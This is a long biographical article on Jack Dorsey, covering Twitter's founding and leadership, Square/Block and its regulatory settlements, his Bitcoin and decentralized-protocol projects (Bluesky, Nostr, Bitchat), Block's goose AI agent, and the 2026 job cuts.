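# Jack Dorsey: Twitter, Block, Bitcoin and public statements on AI

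## Twitter and Square, 2006 to 2022

Jack Dorsey, a programmer and businessman from St. Louis, co-founded the social network Twitter and the payments company Square, now Block. He was chief executive of Twitter from May 2007 to October 2008 and again from July 2015 to November 2021, and he also ran Square throughout the second term. He still runs Block. News reports call him its CEO, its chairman or its "Block Head". Block's *Proxy Statement* (2026) describes Block Head as the company's version of chief executive and also lists Dorsey as chairperson of the board. He has been Block Head since April 2022. Block told the US securities regulator that his responsibilities would stay the same under the new title, according to DT Next's *Jack Dorsey appointed head, chairperson at Block*. At his own request, he takes a salary of $2.75 a year and no shares.

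Much of what Dorsey has argued since leaving Twitter depends on the difference between a protocol and a platform. A protocol is a public set of rules that lets anyone's software exchange messages or money. With email, for example, a person with a Gmail address can write to someone whose employer runs its own mail server, because both servers follow the same published rules. Nobody owns email, so nobody can expel either of them from it. A platform is one company's service. Twitter held the accounts and the record of who followed whom, decided which posts to remove, and could restrict outside software. In 2012 it told the makers of independent Twitter apps that they would need its permission to grow past 100,000 users. People banned from Twitter lost their audience there, while people who fall out with an email provider can switch to another and keep writing to the same contacts. The drawback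 of protocols is that nobody is in charge, so spam is harder to stop and improvements spread slowly.

Open source means software whose code anyone may read, change and reuse. Open-source code and protocols are often used together, but each can be used without the other. Microsoft's Outlook is a closed program that follows the open rules of email, and many companies build closed platforms largely out of open-source parts.

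### From taxi dispatch to Twitter

Dorsey spent his high school years writing open-source software for taxi companies, according to Fortune's *A Twitter guy takes on big banks* (2011). Dispatch software collects short reports of where vehicles are and what job they have, and Dorsey liked it because it showed a city in motion. In an interview in the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter creator Jack Dorsey illuminates the site's founding document. Part I* (2009), he described adding couriers, then taxis, then ambulances and police to this picture, and noticing that ordinary people were missing. Instant messaging suggested a way to include them, since its users posted a line saying what they were doing and friends could see a whole list of these lines at a glance.

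He tried the idea in 2000 on a RIM 850, a forerunner of the BlackBerry that cost about $400 and handled only email. When he emailed an update to a particular address, his program forwarded it to a list of friends. It worked, but almost none of them owned such a device, so most could read his updates only at a desk.

By 2005, American phone companies had begun to pass texts to one another reliably. Dorsey has said more than once that the idea for Twitter became practical when he could text from Cingular to Verizon. Twitter became possible because rival companies had agreed to exchange messages under common rules, though it never offered its own competitors a similar arrangement.

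Dorsey was by then an engineer at Odeo, a San Francisco podcasting start-up founded by Noah Glass and Evan Williams. Williams, who had earlier sold the blogging service Blogger to Google, ran the company. Apple had just added podcasts to iTunes, which left Odeo with little reason to exist. Dorsey recalled in Stanford eCorner's *The Birth of Twitter* (2011) that the staff were not much interested in podcasts anyway. The company split them into small groups to come up with something else. On a playground, Dorsey pitched two colleagues a service that would let people text what they were doing to everyone who wanted to know, and would keep a copy on the web. Odeo took about a week to agree, then gave him two weeks to build it with Biz Stone and one other programmer.

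The first post went out on March 21, 2006. Dorsey's accounts of its timing differ slightly. At Stanford he placed it at the end of the two weeks, but in a message that appears in the Los Angeles Times' *Twitter came to life five years ago this week* (2011), he put it eight days after programming began.

Two features of Twitter's early design lasted, the 140-character limit and one-way following. Basic phones split any text longer than 160 characters, so the team reserved 20 for the user's name and left the rest for the message. Most social networks of the time required two people to agree to be friends, but a Twitter user could subscribe to another's posts without asking for anything in return. Dorsey justified this by saying that users were watching what someone produced, not the person. One-way following made it easy for a stranger, a newspaper or a president to gather an enormous audience.

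Twitter opened to the public in July 2006. Williams, who felt he had let Odeo's backers down, bought the company back from them, including Twitter. *I was wrong about Twitter* (Helft, 2013) puts the price at about $2 million. Twitter became a separate company in April 2007, and Dorsey became its chief executive the next month.

### Who founded it

Twitter's official founders are Dorsey, Williams and Stone. Williams named the three in an October 2008 post on the company blog, *Meet our CEO and Chairman, Again*. He credited Dorsey with the idea of a status message and Stone with helping to design the prototype, but did not mention Glass.

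*Hatching Twitter*, a 2013 book by Nick Bilton, then a reporter at The New York Times, makes the fullest case for Glass. Bilton sets the decisive conversation in a parked car on Valencia Street, late on a rainy night in early 2006. He told an NPR interviewer that Glass, who was lonely and going through a divorce, saw in Dorsey's status updates a way for people to feel less alone (WAER, *Nick Bilton On Twitter's Creation Myth & 'Forgotten Founder'*, 2013). According to *Twitter genesis shrouded in mystery*, a 2013 article by Chapman for the news agency AFP that compared the competing accounts, Glass then championed and led the project inside Odeo, while Stone worked on the design and Dorsey and a programmer named Florian Weber wrote the code.

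The competing accounts have much in common. Bilton accepts that Dorsey had raised the status idea before the night in the car. Glass has never claimed to be the sole inventor; he called Twitter "a group effort" and added that without him it would not exist. Both stories about the name begin with a vibrating phone, which led to the word "twitch" and then to nearby words in the dictionary, but Dorsey says "we" did this, while Bilton says Glass did it alone at home. The evidence supports Dorsey as the source of the concept, although the early date of his sketch for it, which he did not put online until around Twitter's launch, rests on his word. There is much less support for the idea that he was the sole inventor, which he left uncorrected in later interviews. Bilton said he had believed it until he began reporting and found that about a dozen people had been in the room.

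Williams dismissed Glass in 2006, before Twitter mattered commercially. Bilton writes that Dorsey had privately pressed for the dismissal and then let Williams take the blame.

### The removal in October 2008

Dorsey's first term lasted seventeen months. Twitter grew roughly tenfold and raised two rounds of investment in that time, but it crashed so often that its error page, a cartoon whale, became a joke. On October 16, 2008, the company announced that Williams would replace him.

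The public explanation was gentle. Williams wrote that the company needed "a focused approach from a single leader" and that the board had nothing but praise for Dorsey. Stone told reporters that Twitter had two strong leaders and had to pick one. Fred Wilson, an investor on the board, was a little blunter. Social Media Today's *Twitter shuffles deck* reports him saying that Williams was the better fit on product, operations and business. These statements are on the record and date from the time, but they come from people who wanted the change to look calm.

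Almost everything else goes back to Bilton. Griffith (2015), in *Let's remember why Jack Dorsey was fired as Twitter's CEO*, collected the charges from his book:

- Dorsey managed people badly and communicated little with investors.
- Twitter ran up a text-message bill that apparently reached six figures.
- Dorsey argued constantly with Williams.
- He left for drawing and sewing classes while the site was failing.

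Fortune's *6 things we learned from 'Hatching Twitter'* (2013) reports that the engineer Greg Pass, looking for the cause of the crashes, discovered that Twitter had no backup of its database, so a single failure could have erased every user and every post. According to Bilton, the board gave Dorsey three months to turn things around but did not wait that long. Wilson and another director, Bijan Sabet, took him to breakfast at the Clift Hotel and told him he was being removed as chief executive. He replaced Williams as chairman but had no active role.

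The articles that repeat these charges all draw on one book, so they don't confirm it independently. Some of the charges have other support. The crashes happened in public, and Bilton's account of the breakfast rests partly on Dorsey's own recollection, as the passage in Boing Boing (2013) shows. Dorsey also partly conceded the point about management. According to Fortune's *Jack's back* (2011), he had alluded to weaknesses in communicating and managing, and said he had since improved. The evening classes have the thinnest support as a cause. Bilton says they annoyed colleagues, but a board with a failing website and two rival executives hardly needed them as a reason. No account supports the idea that Dorsey chose to step aside, and he compared the experience to a punch in the stomach.

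### Square

Dorsey's next company came out of a conversation with Jim McKelvey, a St. Louis entrepreneur and glass artist who had employed him as a teenage intern. McKelvey had lost the sale of a piece of glasswork worth about $2,000 because he could not accept the buyer's credit card. The two founded Square in 2009. That September, Dorsey told a St. Louis audience only that he had a new venture in "stealth mode", according to the St. Louis Beacon's *Jack Dorsey 140 characters or less* (2009).

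McKelvey's problem was common. To take cards, a business normally had to apply to a bank for a merchant account, pass a credit check, rent a terminal and pay a changing mix of monthly and per-sale fees. This was seldom worth the trouble for someone selling at a weekend market.

Square simplified both the hardware and the paperwork needed to accept cards. Its reader, which went on sale in 2010, was a small plastic square that plugged into a phone's headphone socket. When the seller swiped a card, its magnetic stripe passed a sensor like the head of a tape player and produced a faint electrical signal. The phone received the signal as audio through the socket's microphone contact, and Square's app decoded it into a card number. The app sent the payment to Square, the customer signed on the screen with a finger, and Square sent a receipt by text or email.

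Simpler paperwork mattered at least as much. Square held the account with the card system itself and let small sellers operate under it, so they could sign up in minutes without going to a bank. In return, Square took on the risk of fraud and disputed charges. From 2011 it charged a flat 2.75 percent per swipe, the source of the figure in Dorsey's $2.75 salary. The first readers passed card data to the phone unencrypted, and Verifone, which made conventional terminals, publicly attacked Square over this in 2011. Square moved to encrypted readers.

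Square had 10 employees in December 2009 and more than 100 by June 2011. By 2013 it had added an online marketplace where its sellers could open shops, according to the San Jose Mercury News' *With looming Twitter IPO and Square's new digs* (2013). Square and Twitter were both designed to remove steps, but neither was a protocol, and every Square payment went through the company on its terms.

### Running two companies

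Dorsey's return to Twitter began in October 2010, when the board replaced Williams with Dick Costolo, the chief operating officer. Williams presented this as his own choice, but Bilton describes a coup and says Dorsey had lobbied directors and employees for it from outside. Dorsey returned as executive chairman in March 2011, in charge of product. Fortune's *Jack Dorsey the man with two brains* (2011) reported that he was soon spending eight to ten hours a day at Twitter and then eight to ten more at Square, a few blocks away.

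Costolo resigned in the summer of 2015 as user growth slowed, and Dorsey became interim chief executive in July. The board made the appointment permanent on October 5. *Twitter co-founder is glad Jack's back* (Hackett, 2015) reported that Williams, who was still a director, publicly praised the decision. On October 14, Square filed to go public, with Dorsey owning 24.4 percent of the company. Square warned investors in the filing that his job at Twitter might take time and attention away from Square. It went public that November at $9 a share, which valued it at about $2.9 billion, roughly half its valuation by private investors a year earlier.

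Griffith objected at the time mainly because she thought investors had forgotten how Dorsey's first term ended, and less because of his hours. Investors wanted a visionary like Steve Jobs, who had run Apple and the film studio Pixar at the same time. Shareholders later also complained about performance and conflicts of interest. *Jack of Two Trades*, from the business newsletter Not Boring, listed these complaints alongside the one about his time.

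By the end of February 2020, Square's share price had risen more than eightfold since the offering, while Twitter's was only modestly higher than on the day Dorsey's appointment became permanent. Share prices depend on more than how a chief executive divides his time, and Twitter had been the more troubled company to begin with. Still, Twitter's shareholders seemed to have more reason to complain than Square's, and could fairly ask whether Dorsey was giving their company less of his attention.

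### The second term at Twitter

On October 30, 2019, Dorsey announced that Twitter would stop accepting political advertising worldwide. He wrote that the reach of political messages "should be earned, not bought," arguing that payment removes people's decision to follow an account or repeat a post. The ban took effect on November 22 and covered candidates, parties and legislation. Twitter also limited whom advertisers promoting causes could target. Dorsey received a good deal of praise for the contrast with Facebook, which had just refused to fact-check politicians' advertisements.

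Critics replied that unknown challengers use advertising to catch up with incumbents who already have large followings. Dorsey had anticipated this and pointed to movements that had grown without paid reach, though this answers the objection better for movements than for first-time candidates for local office. Little money was at stake, as Twitter's finance chief said political advertisers had spent less than $3 million on the service during the 2018 midterm elections. Twitter's share price fell by about a fifth in October 2019, after poor quarterly results and faults in the advertising software. Some accounts blame the ban for the fall, but the ban came later.

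Four months later Dorsey nearly lost the job again. Elliott Management, a hedge fund that buys stakes in companies and presses for changes, had acquired about $1 billion of Twitter stock and nominated four directors in order to replace him. It objected to the weak share price and to Dorsey splitting his time between Twitter and Square. He had also weakened his position by announcing that he might live in Africa for up to six months of 2020. Dorsey was vulnerable because Twitter had one class of stock and he owned only about 2 percent of it, whereas Mark Zuckerberg controls Facebook through shares with extra votes. Elon Musk, already one of Twitter's best-known users, posted in support of Dorsey.

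Twitter and Elliott settled on March 9, 2020, and Dorsey stayed as chief executive. Elliott and the investment firm Silver Lake, which invested $1 billion, each received a board seat. Twitter agreed to buy back $2 billion of its shares and to have a committee of directors review how the company was led. The review left Dorsey in place, but he now had growth targets to meet, and the investor that had tried to remove him was represented on the board overseeing him.

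For years Twitter had let national leaders post things for which it would have punished other users, because it believed the public had an interest in seeing them. In May 2020 it began attaching warnings to some of Donald Trump's posts, and it did so more often after the November election. On January 6, 2021, when Trump's supporters stormed the US Capitol, Twitter locked his account for twelve hours. On January 8 it permanently suspended the account, which had about 88 million followers, citing the risk of further incitement to violence.

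Dorsey explained the decision the following week in a series of posts. He believed it was right, given the threat to people's physical safety, but took no pride in it. He also wrote that it "sets a precedent I feel is dangerous", because it showed how much power one company had over public conversation. He argued that the usual check on that power was that a banned user could go elsewhere. Within days of the decision, Apple, Google and Amazon had each cut off Parler, a rival network popular with Trump's supporters, which made that check look weaker. Dorsey did not think the companies had coordinated, but he worried that they could cut off a network without needing to.

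Dorsey's defense of the ban is consistent with his doubts about it only if the emergency was exceptional, and he later became more doubtful. In May 2022, after Musk said he would restore Trump's account, Dorsey agreed that permanent bans were generally a failure, with exceptions such as spam and illegal conduct. He also said that banning Trump had been a business decision and that it should not have been one.

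Dorsey resigned as Twitter's chief executive on November 29, 2021, with immediate effect, and Parag Agrawal, the chief technology officer, succeeded him. In a letter to staff, Dorsey wrote that the company was ready to move on from its founders and that depending on a founder was "a single point of failure". He also cited his confidence in Agrawal and said the decision to leave was his own. Square changed its name to Block days later.

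Musk offered to buy Twitter in April 2022 for $54.20 a share, or about $44 billion. Dorsey, who remained a director until that May, had come to think that Twitter should have been a protocol, and had started a project named Bluesky to design one. He supported the sale, though ownership by one person might seem the opposite of a protocol. On the night the board accepted the offer, he wrote that in principle nobody should own or run Twitter, but that as long as it had to be a company, "Elon is the singular solution I trust." He thought control by Wall Street and the advertising business was worse, which is understandable after his experience with Elliott. But his reasoning relied heavily on Musk's character, five months after Dorsey had warned his staff about founder-led companies.

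When Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter closed in October 2022, Dorsey moved his roughly 18 million shares into Musk's private company instead of taking cash as other shareholders did. The shares were worth about $978 million at the offer price and gave him a stake of about 2.4 percent in the new company.

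## Bitcoin, Bluesky and Nostr

Dorsey's argument for protocols grew out of his years at Twitter. Investors, advertisers and governments can all pressure a company that owns a network. Elliott Management could threaten Dorsey's job because it had bought Twitter stock. Advertisers could withdraw their money if they disliked the posts beside their ads. Governments could threaten to block the service or go after its staff. In June 2023, Dorsey said India had threatened to shut Twitter down and raid employees' homes over posts about farmers' protests. An Indian minister called his claim an outright lie. A protocol has no shares, advertising department or head office, so a government that wants a post removed has to find every server carrying it. Dorsey later made the same argument about AI companies.

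Dorsey made his fullest case for open protocols in *The End of Social Media* (Solana, 2024), a May 2024 interview with Pirate Wires founder Mike Solana. He called Twitter's dependence on brand advertising its "core, critical sin" and said he saw "absolutely no way" for social media companies to resist censorship without moving to open protocols.

Dorsey presents a protocol as the original plan for Twitter. In August 2022, he wrote that his biggest regret was that Twitter became a company, and that he had wanted it to be a protocol (Fortune, 2022). In a podcast interview, Revolution.Social's *Jack Dorsey on Selling Twitter, Leaving Bluesky & What He's Building Next*, he said a protocol was the "pure expression" of Twitter from the first day. The early history only partly supports this. Twitter let outside programmers build on it freely for several years, but it always held the accounts itself,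 and it took investors' money during Dorsey's own first term. Dorsey was executive chairman when it restricted independent apps in 2012. The protocol looks more like an idea he came to later than a plan others took from him.

His longest self-criticism came on December 13, 2022, while Musk was releasing internal documents about Twitter's past moderation decisions. In a blog post, Dorsey wrote that "the biggest mistake I made" was to keep investing in tools for Twitter to manage the public conversation, when it should have built tools for users to manage it themselves. Gizmodo printed the sentence in full. He thought the choice had given the company too much power and exposed it to outside pressure. It had suited Twitter as a public company, he wrote, but was "the wrong thing for the internet and society", according to the Washington Examiner. He set out three principles that Twitter had failed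 to meet:

- Social media must withstand control by companies and governments.
- Only the author of a post may remove it.
- Moderation works best when users choose the algorithm that selects what they see.

Dorsey took the blame, and said he had completely given up pushing for these ideas once an activist investor arrived in 2020. He also called the attacks on his former employees dangerous (Wagner, 2022, *Former Twitter CEO Jack Dorsey defends the company's sale to Elon Musk*). He was a little hard on himself about giving up, since Twitter kept funding Bluesky through 2021. The second principle is the hardest to defend. It would protect a dissident's post from a government, but it would also protect a stalker's post of someone's home address. Dorsey conceded that it raised significant problems.

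### How Bitcoin works

In his January 2021 posts about suspending Trump, Dorsey described Bitcoin as the model for the internet because no person or organization controls Bitcoin. Someone using the name Satoshi Nakamoto published the design in 2008. Thousands of computers each keep a copy of the same ledger, a list of every bitcoin payment. To pay someone, an owner uses wallet software to write a transaction and sign it with a private key, a secret number that only the owner should have. The signature proves that the holder of the key approved the payment, without revealing the key. Computers on the network reject the transaction if the signature is wrong or the owner has already spent the coins. Otherwise, they pass it along.

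Specialized machines called miners then gather waiting transactions into a block and race to solve a puzzle that takes an enormous number of guesses. About every ten minutes one of them succeeds, adds its block to the ledger, and collects new bitcoin and fees. The others can check the answer almost instantly. Anyone who wanted to erase an old payment would have to redo the puzzle for its block and for every later block, faster than the rest of the network adds new ones.

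No bank has to approve a Bitcoin payment, and none can freeze or reverse it. This also means nobody can refund a fraud victim or replace a lost key.

### What Dorsey did with Bitcoin

Cash App, Square's payment app for individuals, tested bitcoin sales with some customers in late 2017 and made them widely available in 2018. Block reports a great deal of revenue from these sales because it counts the full price of the coins, but it keeps only about 3 percent of that revenue, according to Axios' *Block settles with New York for $40 million over compliance failures* (2025). Customers who leave their coins in Cash App trust Block to hold them, which brings back the middleman that Bitcoin was designed to remove.

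In 2019 Dorsey set up a small team at Square, now called Spiral, to pay programmers to improve Bitcoin's open-source code. In February 2021 he and the musician Jay-Z pledged 500 bitcoins to a trust for Bitcoin development, at first in Africa and India. Square also bought bitcoin for itself. In October 2020 it paid $50 million for 4,709 bitcoins, or about $10,600 each, and in February 2021 it paid $170 million for another 3,318, or about $51,200 each. The price fell below $20,000 in 2022 but later rose well above what Square had paid in either purchase. Since 2024 Block has also spent a tenth of its monthly gross profit from bitcoin products on buying more.

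At a conference in Miami in June 2021, Dorsey said he would be working on Bitcoin if he were not at Square or Twitter. He left Twitter that November, and on December 1 Square announced it would become Block. The parent company needed its own name because it now owned Cash App and the music service Tidal as well as the original Square business. The new name referred to, among other things, neighborhood blocks, building blocks and blockchains, the type of ledger Bitcoin uses.

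That same month Dorsey quarreled with investors over "Web3", their name for new internet services built on blockchains, in which users would own tokens. Dorsey wrote: "You don't own 'web3.' The VCs and their LPs do." VCs are venture capital firms, and LPs are the limited partners whose money they invest. He thought Web3 would be another centralized business under a different label. Marc Andreessen, whose firm Andreessen Horowitz was among the largest investors in such projects, blocked him on Twitter. Balaji Srinivasan, a former partner there, replied that Twitter had started out open and become a corporation, and that Web3 at least offered the possibility of something better.

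Dorsey had a good point about projects whose founders and investors had reserved large shares of the tokens for themselves before the public could buy any. Bitcoin had no such reserve, though early miners collected many coins cheaply. Dorsey's alternative was "Web5", a system to let people control their own identity and data using Bitcoin and other open technology. A Block unit called TBD proposed it in June 2022, and Block closed the unit in late 2024.

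In December 2023, Block began selling Bitkey, a Bitcoin wallet designed to reduce users' dependence on companies. The wallet has three keys, and any two can move money. The customer's phone holds one, a small separate device holds another, and Block's server holds the third. Block cannot spend the coins alone, but it can help a customer who has lost the phone or the device.

The other project was OCEAN, a mining pool. Miners join pools to share their rewards, since a small miner working alone might wait years to mine a block. The pool's operator normally chooses which transactions go into the block, so a government could press a few operators to leave some out. In November 2023 Dorsey led a $6.2 million seed round for OCEAN, which planned to give miners more of that choice. Within weeks, users accused OCEAN of censorship because its default settings excluded certain transactions, including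 some from a privacy tool. OCEAN then offered miners other settings.

### Cash App's settlements

On January 15, 2025, 48 state regulators announced an $80 million settlement with Block, which owns Cash App, over weak controls against money laundering, according to CSBS's *State Regulators Issue $80 Million Penalty to Block, Inc., Cash App*. Block also had to hire an independent consultant to review those controls.

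The next day the CFPB, the federal regulator for consumer finance, ordered Block to pay customers between $75 million and $120 million, plus a $55 million penalty. It found that Block had failed to investigate payments that customers reported as unauthorized. Block told customers to ask their banks to reverse these payments, and then contested the banks' requests. For years, the phone number printed on the Cash App card led to a recording. Customers who searched online for another number reached criminals posing as Cash App staff, who tricked them into revealing their passwords. Block said it strongly disagreed with the CFPB's description but had settled to put the matter behind it.

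In April New York's financial regulator settled with Block for another $40 million, in a case that dealt more directly with bitcoin, and installed an independent monitor. According to Axios, Block automatically stopped transfers to a wallet linked to terrorism only if those links made up more than 10 percent of the wallet's activity. The regulator also found that 25 to 30 people connected to a Russian criminal group had opened 8,539 accounts. BankersOnline's *Block, Inc. to pay $40M for failures in BSA/AML program* (2025) reports that the backlog of unreviewed alerts about suspicious activity rose from 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 in 2020. Block took an average of 129 days to turn an alert into a report to the authorities.

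In the CFPB's case, customers could get money back because a regulator could order a company to pay them. Dorsey's argument tends to leave out this benefit of having an owner. Most of the case concerned ordinary dollar payments, so it is not evidence against Bitcoin.

### Bluesky

On December 11, 2019, Dorsey announced that Twitter would fund a team of up to five people to develop an open standard for social media. He hoped Twitter would eventually become one of many services using it. He had been reading *Protocols, Not Platforms*, an essay by Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt. Masnick proposed letting users choose among competing filters for the same conversation, so that no single company has to decide what everyone may say.

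Progress was slow. Twitter gathered specialists in a group chat, but they could not agree on an approach. In August 2021 Twitter chose Jay Graber, a programmer, to lead the project. Graber set up Bluesky as a separate company that October, citing Twitter's "very entrenched existing incentives". Dorsey joined Bluesky's board in early 2022.

Dorsey started the Bluesky project while he was Twitter's chief executive, and Twitter's shareholders paid for it. The initial funding was $13 million, though Dorsey has put it at $14 million. Graber founded the Bluesky company, ran it and held the largest share of it. Some press reports call Dorsey the founder of Bluesky, which is wrong if they mean the company.

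Twitter was supposed to supply the users and the app while Bluesky supplied the protocol. After Musk bought Twitter, the company cut ties with Bluesky, which then needed new funding and its own app. Bluesky opened the app to invited users in February 2023, raised $8 million from investors that July, and opened to the public in February 2024.

### How Nostr works

Nostr is a much simpler design. A Brazilian programmer who uses the name fiatjaf wrote it in 2020, partly out of frustration with Twitter's moderation. A post travels from writer to reader in five steps:

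1. The writer's app creates two keys. The private key is a secret number. The public key, which the app calculates from it, is the writer's identity on the network. Nobody has to approve the account.
2. The app puts the text of the post into a small package together with the public key, the time and a code for the type of message.
3. It calculates a short fingerprint of the package and signs that with the private key. If anyone later changes even one letter, the fingerprint and signature will no longer match.
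4. The app sends the package to several relays, which are servers that anyone can run. Each relay's operator decides whether to keep it.
5. A reader's app asks its own list of relays for posts from the public keys that the reader follows. It checks the signatures, discards duplicates and displays the posts.

If a relay refuses to carry a writer's posts, the writer keeps their name and followers and can still reach followers who use other relays by posting there. But control of the account depends entirely on the writer's private key. Nobody can reset a lost key, and a thief who copies it can post as its owner indefinitely.

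Bluesky's AT Protocol leaves more of the work to servers. Each user's posts sit on a personal data server, which normally also keeps the signing key, so people can log in with an ordinary password and reset it if they forget it. Another server, also called a relay, collects updates from all the personal data servers into one stream. The app's servers read this stream and turn it into threads, search results and like counts. Users can move to a different data server without losing their followers, and other companies can build competing apps on the same posts. But collecting and sorting everybody's posts costs far more than running a Nostr relay, and most users remain on servers that Bluesky runs.

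Dorsey began funding Nostr in December 2022, when he sent fiatjaf about 14 bitcoins, then worth around $245,000. Press reports put his total support at $5 million by May 2023 and $10 million by June 2024. In July 2025 he gave another $10 million to a collective of Nostr developers. Block now bases Buzz, its workplace software for people and AI agents, on Nostr.

### Why Dorsey left Bluesky

Dorsey had already deleted his Bluesky account when he disclosed on May 4, 2024 that he was no longer on its board. Days later he told Solana that Bluesky was "literally repeating all the mistakes we made" at Twitter. He objected to its structure as a company with venture capital and a board, and to its tools for moderating and removing users. He had wanted an open-source protocol, but Gizmodo reported that he now considered Bluesky just "another app". He respected Graber, who had been under great pressure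 to keep the project alive, but no longer agreed with its direction. He said Nostr had every quality he had been looking for in 2019.

Masnick, whose essay Dorsey cited again in the interview, disagreed. In Techdirt's *Bluesky Is Building The Decentralized Social Media Jack Dorsey Wants* (2024), he argued that Bluesky had kept to its plan and had added an app only because Twitter was no longer going to provide one. The app brought with it moderation, which Dorsey was tired of. Masnick also thought the open protocol was a better defense against investors than having no company. If Bluesky's owners made the service worse, a competitor could offer the same posts and contacts in a better app, and users could easily switch. Knowing this, the owners would have less reason to make it worse. A protocol also needs ordinary users, most of whom will never care how it works.

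Masnick was an outsider when he wrote this, though he joined Bluesky's board later that year. His argument depends on credible competitors, which were mostly hypothetical in 2024 because Bluesky ran nearly everything. Dorsey's concern about investors was also reasonable. In March 2026 Graber stepped down as chief executive, and Toni Schneider, a venture capitalist, became interim chief executive. Still, Masnick better answered the charge that Bluesky was only another app, because other people could already run their own data servers and build on the protocol.

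He was also right about ordinary users. Bluesky had more than 48 million registered accounts in December 2026, though only 1.5 million people used it daily in September 2025. One count put Nostr at 18 million users in May 2023, but that figure is unreliable because anyone can generate thousands of keys for free.

### Resisting censorship and limiting abuse

Bluesky took up moderation in response to its users' complaints, not for the sake of its investors. In July 2023 users discovered that it allowed racial slurs in account names, and many stopped posting in protest. The company apologized, changed its rules and set up a safety team. When millions of people joined after the US election in November 2024, Bluesky received 42,000 reports of abuse in one day, compared with 360,000 in all of 2023.

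Nostr has no central team to receive such reports. Relay operators can refuse material, apps can filter it and users can mute one another. Some relays charge a fee to keep spammers out. In May 2024, the month Dorsey left Bluesky, a wave of "vote Trump" spam appeared there. It came from Nostr, where accounts are free to create, through software that copies posts between networks.

Dorsey's preferred remedy, letting users choose their own algorithms, works fairly well for spam and insults, because the harm lies in having to read them. It does much less for someone whose home address or intimate photographs are circulating. That person can mute the post, but people who might act on it can still see it, and it stays available as long as one relay hosts it. This also protects a dissident whose government wants a post removed. Telling these cases apart reliably requires someone's judgment, and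 Dorsey wanted to take that judgment away from companies.

Bluesky's arrangement seems better for most people because the company moderates its own app, and users who dislike its decisions can take their accounts and contacts elsewhere. Nostr makes more sense for people with a serious reason to fear whoever controls the servers.

### Bitchat

Bitchat, a messaging app that Dorsey released in test form in July 2025, needs no internet connection, account or central server. Each phone passes encrypted messages by Bluetooth to other phones nearby, which pass them on until they reach the recipient. Each hop has a range of 30 to 100 meters, according to the Free Press Journal. When the internet is available, Bitchat can also send messages over Nostr. Within days of the release, a security researcher showed that an attacker could impersonate another user, and Dorsey added a warning that no outside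 expert had reviewed the app's security.

People in Nepal downloaded Bitchat nearly 50,000 times on one day of protests in September 2025, and downloads also rose in Uganda and Iran during internet shutdowns in January 2026.

Apple removed Bitchat from its Chinese App Store in February 2026 at the request of China's internet regulator, according to Finance Magnates' *Apple Removes Dorsey's Bitchat in China Citing "Social Mobilization Rules"*. Dorsey made this public in April. The regulator relied on a rule that requires a security assessment for apps that can influence public opinion or mobilize people, according to Mendes's *Apple pulls Jack Dorsey's messaging app from the Chinese App Store*. Apple also withdrew the test version.

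India went further. In July 2026, protesters in Delhi started using Bitchat after the authorities cut off internet access at their site, and more than 330,000 people in India used it on July 23. That day, a cybercrime unit of India's Home Ministry ordered GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site that hosts Bitchat's code, to take the code down. It said the app's design could help people evade lawful surveillance and organize during riots or terrorist attacks. The Internet Freedom Foundation, an Indian digital rights group, called the order unconstitutional. In October, Apple removed the app from its Indian store at the IT ministry's demand, according to The New Indian Express' *Apple pulls offline messaging app Bitchat from India store* (2026). The app also disappeared from Google's store. Government sources quoted in Senjo's *India orders removal of Jack Dorsey's Bitchat app from stores* (2026)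 said that letting anyone pass messages by Bluetooth was a law-and-order concern.

These removals partly support Dorsey's argument. Officials had no central Bitchat server to shut down, and removing an app from a store does not delete it from phones that already have it. But new users still needed Apple or Google to get the app, and both companies had offices, customers and revenue to protect. In late July Bitchat's developers added a way for Android users to pass the app directly from phone to phone. iPhone owners in China and India have no comparable option, because Apple controls how apps reach their phones.

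## AI at Block and the 2026 job cuts

Block released goose, its open-source AI agent, on January 28, 2025. An AI agent uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. It can open a faulty program's files, change the code and run the tests, rather than just suggest a repair as a chatbot would. Block's license lets other companies build goose into products they sell (Block, 2025).

Goose relies on a separate language model. If a programmer asks why a test is failing, goose sends the model the question and a list of the tools goose can operate. The model returns a next step, such as opening a particular file. Goose opens the file, sends back the contents and receives another step, and the cycle repeats until the test passes or the programmer stops it. Block (2025) promised on its open-source site that goose would ask for confirmation before changing anything.

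Many models can do this job because they only have to read text and reply with text. According to Fortune (2025), users could choose OpenAI's o1 or the R1 model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that Dorsey had praised. They could also run a model on their own computer, so their code never left it. Goose connects to databases and other programs through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard developed by Anthropic, the maker of Claude, with help from Block. The maker of a database can write one connector that any agent following the protocol can use.

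A company that uses goose can therefore change its AI supplier without replacing its tools. It still depends on the supplier it picks, because the owner of a closed model can raise the price or turn a customer away. A company can avoid this by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download.

By Block's own measurement, goose was on track to save 25 percent of manual hours inside the company, according to Sequoia's podcast interview *Block CTO Dhanji Prasanna*. About 54,650 people had bookmarked goose's code on GitHub by October 2026, but Amplifying's *Goose* (2026) ranked it only 26th among 40 command-line agents by the work that programmers publicly credit to them.

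### The Agentic AI Foundation

Although goose's code was open, Block still owned the trademarks and decided what to build next. Manik Surtani, then Block's head of open source, later recalled in *Who Keeps It Open?* that people would not bet their businesses on infrastructure that one vendor controlled. He went on to become technology chief of the foundation that took over goose.

On December 9, 2025, Block, Anthropic and OpenAI launched the Agentic AI Foundation under the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that looks after widely used open-source software. Block contributed goose, Anthropic contributed the Model Context Protocol, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a standard format for telling coding agents how a software project works. Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft joined as top-tier members, according to the Agentic AI Foundation (2025). Each project's maintainers make its technical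 decisions together with steering committees. Block (2025) compared the foundation's intended role to that of the web's standards body.

Surtani presented the launch as a stand against AI that stays "closed and proprietary for the benefit of few". That is generous, since Anthropic and OpenAI gave away the connections between models and tools but kept their leading models closed. The founding top-tier members also paid $350,000 each (Willison, 2025, *Agentic AI Foundation*), so the neutral body relies on money from some of the largest AI companies. Still, no single company can now change the rules for everyone else, as Twitter did for independent app makers in 2012.

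### The cuts of February 2026

On February 26, 2026, Dorsey announced that Block would shrink from over 10,000 people to just under 6,000. Some analysts called it the largest cut by share of staff in S&P 500 history, according to Tech Brew (2026).

Block was profitable before the job cuts. Its gross profit, which is revenue minus the direct costs of providing its services, was $2.87 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025, up 24 percent from a year earlier, according to Block's *Q4 2025 Shareholder Letter*. Operating income was $485 million. Net income was only $116 million, mainly because Block's bitcoin had lost $234 million in value. In the letter, Dorsey wrote that a much smaller team using AI tools "can do more and do it better". He thought most companies were late to see this, and predicted that within a year the majority would "reach the same conclusion and make similar structural changes".

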